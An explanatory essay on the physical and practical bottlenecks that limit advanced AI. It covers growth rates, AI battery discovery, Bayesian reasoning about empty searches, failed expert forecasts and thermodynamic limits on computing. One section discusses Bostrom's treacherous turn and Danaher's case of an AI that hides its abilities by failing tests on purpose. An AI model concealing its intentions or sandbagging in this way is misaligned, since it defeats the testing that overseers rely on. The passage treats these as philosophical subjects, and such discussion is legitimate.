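# Physical and economic bottlenecks on what advanced AI can achieve

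## What could limit advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) produces answers, designs and instructions. Turning these into medicines, machines or income also requires experiments, factories, energy, permission, and people willing to pay. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much these requirements, together with the laws of nature, would limit a very capable AI system.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American income per person will be about 3 percent above its old trend in 2040. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that once machines do all the work, physical output could double roughly every year.

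The two figures are answers to somewhat different questions. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines take over tasks gradually and people still do some of them in 2040, while Binder assumes full automation from the start and counts physical goods instead of income. But there is also a real disagreement, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of it to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks in production.

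### AGI, superintelligence and the AI of late 2026

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a typical person can, at a competitive cost. The ability requirement follows *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. The cost requirement comes from Binder. It matters because a system that needed a million dollars of computing to do an hour of bookkeeping would not replace bookkeepers.

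Superintelligence is AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly every task. Genewein and colleagues picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The speedup is easy to accept for a proof or software, but harder to accept for a task that consists mostly of waiting for something to grow, wear out or heal. Much of the argument over limits concerns such tasks.

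By late 2026, AI far surpassed the best humans in some fields but fell short of ordinary competence in others. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. AI had already helped solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, wrote a working operating system from an empty folder in eight days by directing more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9 percent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed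 robot, up from 27.6 for the previous version. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, it scored 41.3 percent, up from 17.9, but still failed most of the projects. The business professor Ethan Mollick, cited in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who doubts that AI could cure ageing, for example, may mean any of three things: that we cannot see how AI would do it, that physics forbids it, or that it would take too long, cost too much or find no buyers. People switch between these claims in conversation, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

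When people say they cannot see how something could be done, they are describing what they know. How strongly this suggests that it is impossible depends on who has looked for a way and how hard they have looked.

People who say "physics forbids it" are claiming a physical limit, a bound set by the laws of nature that no technology can pass, such as the speed of light. Many figures that engineers call theoretical limits are narrower than this, because they apply to one design. For example, *Born-Qualified* (Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) points out that in power electronics, the switches that control large currents, commercial silicon devices now outperform the theoretical limit usually quoted for silicon. That limit assumed an older internal layout, and engineers got past it by changing the layout.

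People who say that something would take too long, cost too much or find no buyers are claiming that it faces a practical constraint, meaning a shortage, delay, rule or lack of demand that slows or blocks something physics allows. Practical constraints tend to ease gradually, as somebody builds another plant or a regulator changes a rule. Physical limits are fixed, though people can be wrong about where they lie.

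Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list six kinds of constraint, including fundamental physics, the pace of real-time experiments, the difficulty of rearranging matter, and the hardness of some computations. They concede that the list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Most of the feats people argue about are within known physical limits, so whether they are achievable depends on practical constraints.

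### Level and rate

Some bottlenecks limit the level that anyone can ever reach, such as the maximum charge that a gram of a battery material can hold. Others limit only the rate of progress, such as the years it takes to build a battery factory.

Physical and practical constraints can each limit either how much advanced AI ultimately achieves or how quickly it does so. Genewein and colleagues count among their fundamental limits the fact that organisms, weather and economies run in real time. This limits the rate of progress, because an experiment that nobody can simulate well enough must run at the pace of the system being studied. A permanent practical constraint, such as a ban that every country enforces forever, would cap what AI can achieve just as firmly as a law of physics.

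Binder relies on this distinction when he argues that slow adoption by businesses would at worst delay, not stop, an industrial explosion (rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour). A delay of several years matters little to a reader interested in the year 2100, but it may be all that a government planning for 2035 needs to know about.

Early growth is also a poor guide to the final level. Growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. Genewein and colleagues note that the forces speeding up progress and those slowing it down operate at the same time, and that the difference between them is hard to measure near the start.

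### What growth rates mean

A quantity growing continuously at rate g has a doubling time of 0.693 divided by g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Most published figures compare one year's total with the previous year's, so the table converts them to continuous rates first.

| Growth from one year to the next | Equivalent continuous rate | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
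| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 1.98 percent | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 30 percent | 26.2 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100 percent | 69.3 percent | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top row shows roughly normal growth for a rich country. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that American growth has held near 2 percent a year for 150 years, which compounds to a nearly twentyfold increase. The same increase would take about 11 years at 30 percent a year and a little over four years at 100 percent.

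Economists call it explosive growth when the whole economy expands by about 30 percent a year or more. The middle row is therefore the usual threshold in this debate, and some people expect the economy to cross it. For example, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

The effect of a delay differs greatly across the three rows. If an obstacle holds everything up for three years, the economy reaches each later level of output three years late, whatever its growth rate. With 2 percent growth, output on any later date is about 6 percent lower than it would have been without the delay, while with 100 percent growth it is seven-eighths lower.

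### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits how fast a whole process can run. For example, suppose a plant makes battery cells in three steps. If the coating machines can handle 100 cells an hour, the assembly line 120 and the testing bench 500, the plant can make only 100 cells an hour. A faster testing bench would not increase output. Doubling the speed of the coating machines would raise output only to 120, because the assembly line would then be the bottleneck. Speeding up assembly would raise output further, until another step became the limit.

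Sequential steps behave in much the same way. If a project takes ten years, four of thinking and six of building and waiting, even an AI that thinks instantly would only cut it to six years, a speed-up of 1.7 times. This limit assumes that the building and waiting still take six years, and much of the dispute is about whether a clever enough planner could reduce that time.

Jones notes that although a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The computer does arithmetic very quickly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

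### A better battery, stage by stage

The battery is a useful example because AI has already designed parts of one. In *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built ChatBattery, a system based on a language model, and used it to look for improvements to NMC811, a widely used material for the cathode (positive electrode) of lithium-ion cells.

Liu and colleagues generated ideas easily, even with GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. The model proposed new recipes five at a time, and they fed each batch back in as the starting point for another. They ended with 100 candidates, 89 of them distinct.

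The team then checked which recipes could exist. It discarded those whose electric charges were far from balancing, which left 29, and then those with the most chemical elements, which left 20. The second cut was a practical one, based more on ease of manufacture than on physics. A proper simulation of voltage would have taken too much computing, so the team used the language model to rank the materials by likely voltage, comparing them in pairs. The team then checked the top three with quantum-mechanical calculations.

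Passing such checks does not ensure a good battery, because correct physics can be a poor guide to the finished product. Lithium-sulfur cells have a theoretical capacity of 1,675 milliampere-hours per gram, which Spurgeon and colleagues put at five to ten times that of lithium-ion. Once the cell includes the carbon, binders and metal foils it needs to work, the improvement is about twofold.

In laboratory tests, the three ChatBattery materials stored 174, 169 and 160 milliampere-hours per gram, 18.5 to 28.8 percent more than the roughly 135 for NMC811. But these were measured on the third charging cycle. A car battery has to last for many hundreds of cycles, and in lithium-sulfur cells the loss of capacity speeds up after about 100. If a full charge and discharge takes four hours, 1,000 cycles take five and a half months, even if a laboratory tests a thousand cells side by side. Automation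 can remove the idle time between experiments. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) proposes robotic laboratories for solid battery materials with this aim.

Getting a product approved adds further delay. ChatBattery's materials have not reached that stage, but three gadgets that Claude Fable 5.2 designed and Anthropic announced in November 2026 show the problem on a small scale. Each circuit board was ready to manufacture in less than a day, and the engineers who assembled the prototypes did not need to correct the circuits, according to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*. But the devices had gone through no full electrical validation, thermal testing or commercial certification, according to Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A battery pack, which can catch fire, would need much more testing and certification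 than these gadgets, one of which was a USB speaker.

Most promising materials fail at the manufacturing stage. Spurgeon and colleagues estimate that researchers now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, while the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. Sometimes the laboratory's equipment has no industrial counterpart. A recipe that is affordable for milligrams may be far too expensive for tonnes, or may need a large share of the world's supply of some element. The lag in reaching the market is the best evidence from batteries that relieving one bottleneck exposes another, though it does not prove that manufacturing is inherently slow. Part of the problem is that researchers search for record performance first and consider manufacturing later. *Physics-Informed and Knowledge-Driven Generative AI for Autonomous Discovery* (2026) makes the same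 criticism of today's generative models, and both papers recommend including cost and ease of manufacture in the search from the start, which AI could plausibly do well.

Once built, every new factory needs electricity. Even in Binder's scenario of heavy investment in automation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A battery plant that opened during such a boom would compete for electricity with chip plants, robot makers and data centres.

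A new technology also has to find buyers. Two established families of lithium-ion battery, one based on iron phosphate and the other on the nickel-manganese-cobalt mixture that ChatBattery set out to improve, together hold 80 percent of the market, although neither reaches its theoretical energy density. Across batteries, solar panels and power electronics, Spurgeon and colleagues find that technologies with a wide gap between laboratory record and commercial product tend to have small market shares. Causation may run both ways, since a product that sells attracts money for the engineering that closes the gap. Still, buyers pay for the performance of the manufactured product. Cadmium telluride solar cells have never come close to their theoretical efficiency, even in the laboratory, but commercial panels perform about as well as the laboratory cells and have won customers in a market that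 silicon dominates.

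## If we cannot imagine how AI would do something, is that evidence that it can't?

Suppose a biologist who knows the research on ageing tries to think of a way that AI could stop it, and fails. This is some evidence that nobody can stop ageing, because the biologist is more likely to fail if no method exists. But the evidence may be very weak, depending on how likely the biologist was to find a method if one existed.

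### How much an empty search tells us

Let q be the chance that we would have found a method by now, supposing that one exists. If a method exists, we come up empty with probability 1 − q. If none exists, we are certain to come up empty, leaving aside people who wrongly think they have found one. So an empty search is 1/(1 − q) times as likely when the feat is impossible as when it is possible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

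odds of impossibility after the search = odds before the search × 1/(1 − q)

Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent probability of impossibility, or even odds. If q is 0.1, the odds of impossibility rise to about 1.11 to 1, a probability of about 53 percent. If q is 0.9, they rise to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.

| q | Odds of impossibility multiplied by | Probability of impossibility, starting from 50 percent | Starting from 10 percent |
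| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 53 percent | 11 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91 percent | 53 percent |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 percent | 92 percent |

The last column is for someone who already has good reason to think the feat is possible, perhaps because some animal does it. If a search with a 90 percent chance of finding any existing method found none, this person should still think the feat about as likely to be possible as not. By contrast, we start out nearly certain that a perpetual-motion machine is impossible, because it would violate the conservation of energy, so failing to think of a design makes us barely more certain.

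Nobody can measure q directly, and it is easy to overestimate. If ten research teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of finding a method, q is 89 percent. But if all ten learned the subject from the same textbooks and share a mistaken assumption, q may be little higher than 20 percent.

The value of q describes a search by people, but the question is what an AI might find. A superintelligence would search better than large groups of experts, so it would probably find many methods that people had missed. Similarly, a weak chess player should expect to lose to a grandmaster even without being able to say how the grandmaster will win.

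### Where people have searched well

People find most of what there is to find when there are few possibilities, many people have looked, and they know the governing laws. In noughts and crosses, an extreme case, anyone can write out every possible game, so if we find no way to force a win, there isn't one, and q is 1.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about energy. However intelligent an AI is, it must get its energy from somewhere, and the possible sources (sunlight, nuclear reactions, the Earth's heat, the tides) are few and familiar. The essay predicts that people will have at least considered any power system a superintelligence might build. This is plausible for the type of power station but less so for the materials inside it, because there are too many possible materials for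 people to have considered more than a small fraction.

The same essay discusses chess, which DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself in less than a day in 2017 before beating Stockfish, then the leading chess program. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. So human players had already found most of the important ideas in chess, although AlphaZero used those ideas well enough to beat every human player. Readers replied that go looks different. One suggested extrapolating from noughts and crosses through chess to go, which would imply that people miss more as the possible strategies get richer.

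Biology has even more possibilities than Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A protein 300 amino acids long could have any of about 10³⁹⁰ sequences, and biologists do not know all the rules by which cells work. For many feats in medicine, then, q is probably low, and our failure to see how AI would achieve them is only weak evidence that it can't.

### The "noseeum" inference

Philosophers of religion worked out much of this logic decades ago. William Rowe argued that some suffering, such as that of a fawn burned in a forest fire, seems to serve no greater good and therefore probably serves none, which would count against a good and all-powerful God. Stephen Wykstra called this step a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra replied that not seeing something is evidence that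 it isn't there only if we could expect to see it if it were. For example, suppose a doctor drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and announces that it has no bacteria on it. The announcement is worthless because the needle would look the same with or without them, so q, in the terms used above, is close to zero.

Wykstra and Timothy Perrine later put the condition in terms of probability, requiring that the chance of seeing nothing be below one half if there were something to see. That means q must be above 0.5, which would take someone from even odds to at least 67 percent confidence that nothing is there. Wykstra meant the condition to apply to evidence strong enough to turn an undecided person into a believer. Bayes' rule has no such threshold, so an empty search with a q of 0.1 still provides a little evidence.

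Perrine and Wykstra also noted that when the same kind of search keeps failing, each new failure can add less evidence that no method exists. The first few failures may rule out the methods that are easy to find, leaving mostly possibilities that this kind of search tends to miss. Fifty more years of thinking about ageing with the same tools might therefore add less evidence than one new instrument that let biologists look somewhere else.

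### Hidden intentions and unimagined abilities

If q is low, people may be tempted to answer every objection by saying that a superintelligence would find a way. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the philosopher John Danaher (2015), examines a similar argument by Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that such an AI could destroy humanity. Critics had proposed testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well for long enough. Bostrom replied that an AI with harmful goals might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, which he called the treacherous turn.

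Danaher compares this with sceptical theism, the view that we cannot predict God's plans, so our failure to see a reason for some evil is little evidence that God lacks one. In both debates, one side appeals to a mind far beyond ours to reject the inference from how things seem to how they are.

Danaher is mainly concerned with hidden intentions, but he also considers an AI that conceals its abilities, one that "plays dumb" by deliberately failing the harder tests. The same reasoning extends to abilities that nobody has thought of yet. Just as good behaviour in a test may not show that an AI has good intentions, our failure to think of a method may not show that there is none. This extension is in one respect easier to accept than Danaher's argument, since it requires only that we have looked in the wrong places, not that the AI has deceived us.

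But Danaher warns that it is hard to limit this kind of reasoning to the cases it was meant for. Critics of sceptical theism describe a walker who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If we can never judge that suffering is pointless, the walker cannot know whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could similarly undermine our reasoning, though only about AI. If good behaviour is never evidence of safety, and an AI can hide how clever it is, then nobody in 2015 could rule out that Google's self-driving car was only pretending to be safe. He leaves open whether this conclusion is absurd and Bostrom's argument needs revising, or whether it is right and people should shut down AI research altogether.

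An unrestricted appeal to unforeseen abilities supports contradictory forecasts. We could use it to conclude that a superintelligence would be able to break any lock, and equally that it would be able to build a lock that nothing could break. Low q weakens one argument for impossibility, but it gives no positive reason to think that any particular feat is possible.

Knowledge of physics and engineering lets us tell possible feats from impossible ones. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, had compared fears about AI to earlier failed prophecies of a transformed world. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It says that the way to win such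 bets is to study the physics and engineering.

This also applies to someone who expects AI to achieve a feat merely because experts have been wrong before. No amount of intelligence will make a plan work if it requires a machine to put out more energy than it takes in, but intelligence might well help if the plan requires a tool that nobody has built.

### What experts wrongly dismissed

Arguments from physics can go wrong too, and powered flight is a well-known case. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that if we double every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. This puts larger machines at a disadvantage, and Newcomb concluded that the first successful one would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require some new metal or new force. His mistake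 was to treat a large aircraft as a scaled-up copy of a small one. Designers can change the shape and materials, and an aircraft gets more lift by flying faster.

In October 1903 Newcomb raised another difficulty. An aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so he could not see how it would land safely. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he doubted that even "the most imaginative inventor" had an answer on paper. He was making the inference at issue here, that there must be a serious obstacle because nobody has thought of a method. Eight weeks later the Wright brothers made their first powered flight. People were slow to absorb the news, and the following March an article in *The Popular Science Monthly* (1904) still described only "dawnings of two possible solutions" to aerial navigation.

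The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made Newcomb one of his main examples in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which Arsov's *Quotes* (2025) excerpts at length. Clarke described two ways that people wrongly judge something impossible. In a *failure of nerve*, the critic has all the relevant facts but does not accept what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that has not yet been discovered.

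The two failures affect different parts of the calculation. A failure of imagination leads the critic to set q too high. In a failure of nerve, somebody had already found a workable method and the critic overlooked or rejected it, so the search was never empty.

Early dismissals of space flight were mostly failures of nerve. In a 1926 paper, Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500 (quoted by Clarke in Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). He concluded that a journey to the Moon was basically impossible. But only the payload has to escape the Earth, so his figures only imply that a rocket needs many times more fuel than payload. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that bringing one pound back from the Moon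 would take a million tons at launch. By Clarke's time the figure was about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had chosen a very wasteful path for the rocket, even though rocket engineers had published better assumptions years earlier.

Bickerton's and Campbell's calculations each ruled out only one way of doing the job, as does the theoretical limit usually quoted for silicon devices.

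Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy was a failure of imagination. He did more than anyone to work out the structure of the atom, yet he made fun of people who expected to harness its energy. Five years after he died in 1937, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction. As Clarke explains in the chapter that makes up Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Rutherford had not allowed for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. The discovery of uranium fission provided one. Clarke adds that as late as 1940, scientists who expected nuclear energy were probably picturing elaborate electrical machines. Almost all of them would have laughed at the idea of releasing it by pushing two pieces of metal together, which is roughly how the simplest atomic bomb works.

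The philosopher Auguste Comte made a similar error in 1835, when he wrote that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers soon worked it out by analyzing starlight with the spectroscope. In both Comte's case and Rutherford's, the method depended on a discovery nobody had yet made, and q for such a method is close to zero however many clever people have thought about the problem.

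### What experts wrongly expected

Experts have also predicted advances that did not happen on time. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no power station sells fusion electricity. In the 1960s American and European aircraft makers planned for large fleets of supersonic airliners. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

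Predictions about space flight have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In a novel he wrote in 1947, Clarke put the first Moon landing in 1978. Most people thought that wildly optimistic, but the landing came nine years earlier. According to The Space Review, the astronomer Patrick Moore told British television viewers in the 1960s that there would probably be a lunar base before the end of the century. In a 1999 foreword, Clarke admitted that he had never imagined people reaching the Moon and then abandoning it, and he blamed politics and economics as much as technology.

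None of these late arrivals was beyond the laws of physics, since the Sun runs on fusion, Concorde flew, and astronauts walked on the Moon. The forecasters misjudged cost, engineering and demand, whereas Newcomb, Bickerton and Rutherford misjudged what was possible at all. The record therefore gives us reason to distrust both people who call a feat impossible because they see no way to do it and people who expect a feat soon because no law of physics rules it out.

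Forecasts that extend a trend line can also be wrong, in either direction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes one failure of each kind. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. Adoption in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

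### How the lists get made

We can't tell from these examples how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. For that, we would need to count all confident dismissals, including the correct ones. Ten mistakes would be a terrible record out of twenty dismissals but an excellent one out of ten thousand. Correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual-motion machines, are hard to count because they get little attention.

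Clarke's First Law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is impossible is "very probably wrong". This is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, but Clarke supports it only with examples of errors. His table of inventions has a similar problem. One column lists things that hardly anyone foresaw, such as X-rays, lasers and nuclear energy, but he included only things that people had by then achieved or discovered. The column therefore shows that unforeseen things can turn out to be possible, but not what share of the things we fail to imagine are possible.

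Selective quotation also makes these mistakes look more clear-cut than they were. In his best-known sentence, Newcomb wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it against him within a few years. But in the October 1903 article that raised the landing problem, he also wrote that people in the twentieth century would quite likely discover natural forces that could carry them between continents faster than any bird, according to Today in Science History. He wrongly thought that flight needed a new discovery, but he did not say that people would never fly.

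### The AI proofs of 2026

Some of the most recent surprises have come from mathematics. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, so anyone who had taken the long failure to prove it as a sign that no proof was within reach had set q too high. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof, found by an Anthropic model, that refuted two standard assumptions about how slow certain computations must be. Computer scientists had relied on those assumptions largely because decades of work had turned up no faster method.

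A single surprise of this kind is not decisive, since even a search with a 90 percent chance of success fails one time in ten. The hundreds of other problems that AI helped to solve that autumn are more impressive, but we could learn more from that figure if we knew how many problems the same models had tried and failed to solve.

In mathematics, people have sometimes failed at a problem for a long time because it was impossible. For thousands of years they tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. In the nineteenth century mathematicians proved that it cannot be done.

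Generalising from mathematics to medicine or engineering also requires care. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof without doing an experiment, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches at the speed of a computer and keep the one that works. Nobody can confirm that a proposed treatment for ageing works without giving it to living things and waiting. Much of what determines how a cell behaves is also still unknown, whereas mathematicians choose their axioms and write them down.

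Biologists know less about the rules of their subject than mathematicians do, so they have probably overlooked more, and their failure to imagine a method is weaker evidence that none exists. But an AI would also find it harder in biology to recognise the right method among many wrong ones. The proofs are good evidence that experts can overlook ideas even in a field they have searched intensively, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI could turn ideas into working treatments or machines.

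### Imagining something does not make it possible

Conversely, being able to picture a capability doesn't prove that it is possible. A plausible method is weaker evidence the more easily people come up with such methods for things that cannot be done. Suppose people would come up with one 50 percent of the time if the feat were possible and 40 percent of the time if it were not. A proposed method would then multiply the odds that the feat is possible by only 1.25, raising a 50 percent probability to about 56 percent.

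For vague ideas the two rates are almost equal, because people can tell a story about nearly anything. The second column of Clarke's table lists things people have imagined for centuries, including aeroplanes, submarines and telephones, but also invisibility, levitation, telepathy and communication with the dead. All of these are easy to picture, so being easy to picture doesn't distinguish the first three from the rest.

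A detailed design is better evidence, provided that people motivated to find flaws have checked it against known physical laws. Even then, people may dispute it, as they have for decades with molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines that assemble products atom by atom. A sound design may also be impossible to build with the technology of its time. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of a mechanical computer in the early nineteenth century and spent a £17,000 government grant and much of his own money trying to build one. He never finished it because nobody could yet cut gears to the precision he needed.

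Newcomb gives an example of a scheme that failed at an earlier stage, an expedition to Texas that Congress paid for in the 1890s to see whether explosions in the sky would bring rain. Scientists who called the attempt absurd were ridiculed, while more cautious people thought it worth a try. Newcomb pointed out that the same people would have laughed at a plan to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite, although the two problems are alike. He was wrong about flight, but he was right that rain over a dry field requires moving in a huge mass of moist air from elsewhere, a task of the same kind as diverting the Gulf Stream.

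## What do the laws of physics rule out?

Newcomb was right about rainmaking because he could estimate how much air someone would have to move. Physicists have similarly estimated the least energy a machine can use to erase a bit of information, the fastest a kilogram of matter can compute, and the most information that can fit in a given space. Distance matters too, because no signal travels faster than light. These limits apply to every machine, but today's hardware is still very far from most of them.

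### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it destroys information. The minimum heat for each bit is

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Resetting a bit produces heat because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state (Lloyd 2000, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). When a computer resets a bit to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before, the difference between the two cases must go somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

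Many steps in a computation destroy no information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so we can always work out the input from the output. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input combinations, and some information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps. In principle, such a machine would take energy from a battery for each step and put it back afterwards. It would still lose at least the energy set by Landauer's limit when it corrected errors, because correcting them means erasing the record of what went wrong.

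Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy use for conventional chips because they constantly erase bits, but a reversible computer could do the same calculation with less energy. Cooling a conventional chip lowers this minimum, but a refrigerator that pumps the heat out into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves.

### Speed and storage

In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on processing speed. He took the energy contained in a mass, given by Einstein's E = mc², and divided it by Planck's constant, h, which relates energy to frequency in quantum mechanics. For one kilogram, this gives

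c²/h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second

Lloyd notes that other physicists criticised Bremermann's derivation for misreading Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gives a similar limit on sounder grounds. They proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E of time to change into a state we could reliably distinguish from the first. A kilogram of matter can therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't change the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

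To reach this speed, a computer would have to convert all its mass into energy. Lloyd calculates that a one-litre version would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates a lower speed of 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

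Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage. A sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. More energy or more room allows more distinguishable arrangements of the contents, and each extra bit requires twice as many arrangements. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole actually reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole, which would be far smaller than a proton, would hold just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

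Lloyd's own estimate of the most information a kilogram of matter in a litre could store, based on the thermodynamics of radiation, is about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Storing one bit per atom would give about 10²⁵ bits, and he sees no physical reason why engineers could not achieve that. But reading 10²⁵ bits would take about 250 years, even at 160 terabytes a second, the total memory speed of a new eight-chip AI server.

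### The speed of light

Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022 (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). A signal to the far side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, or about 120 million cycles of that chip. An AI system spread over several continents therefore can't coordinate every step, and each data centre has to do a lot of work on its own between messages.

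The speed of light limits how quickly signals can cross a computer, but signals in the brain are much slower. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least a millisecond or so to cross the brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a computer the size of a small country could in principle send a signal from end to end about as quickly as a brain does.

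### How close is an AI server to Landauer's floor?

NVIDIA (2026) lists a maximum power of 14.3 kilowatts for its DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips. At full speed the server performs 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the kind of low-precision arithmetic that AI models mostly use. The energy per operation is therefore

14,300 ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules

Comparing this with Landauer's floor depends on how many bits each operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume about 10 bits. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, which loses 8 bits, and they allow a little more for intermediate results. The floor is then 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, and the server uses about 14 million times as much.

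NVIDIA's newer DGX Rubin NVL8 draws about 24 kilowatts and performs 1.4 × 10¹⁷ such operations a second, so each operation uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is less than half the energy the older system uses, but still 6 million times the floor. A real circuit may discard many more than 10 bits per operation, so the table also shows the floor for higher numbers of discarded bits.

| Bits erased per operation | Landauer floor, joules per operation | DGX B200 uses | DGX Rubin NVL8 uses |
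| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 14 million times the floor | 6 million times |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.4 million times | 600,000 times |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 140,000 times | 60,000 times |

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that such comparisons mean little unless we say exactly what we are counting. The figures above cover the whole server at its advertised peak but leave out the building's cooling system. In real use, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) therefore takes 10¹² operations per joule as a realistic figure for 2026 hardware, about a sixth of the Rubin server's peak.

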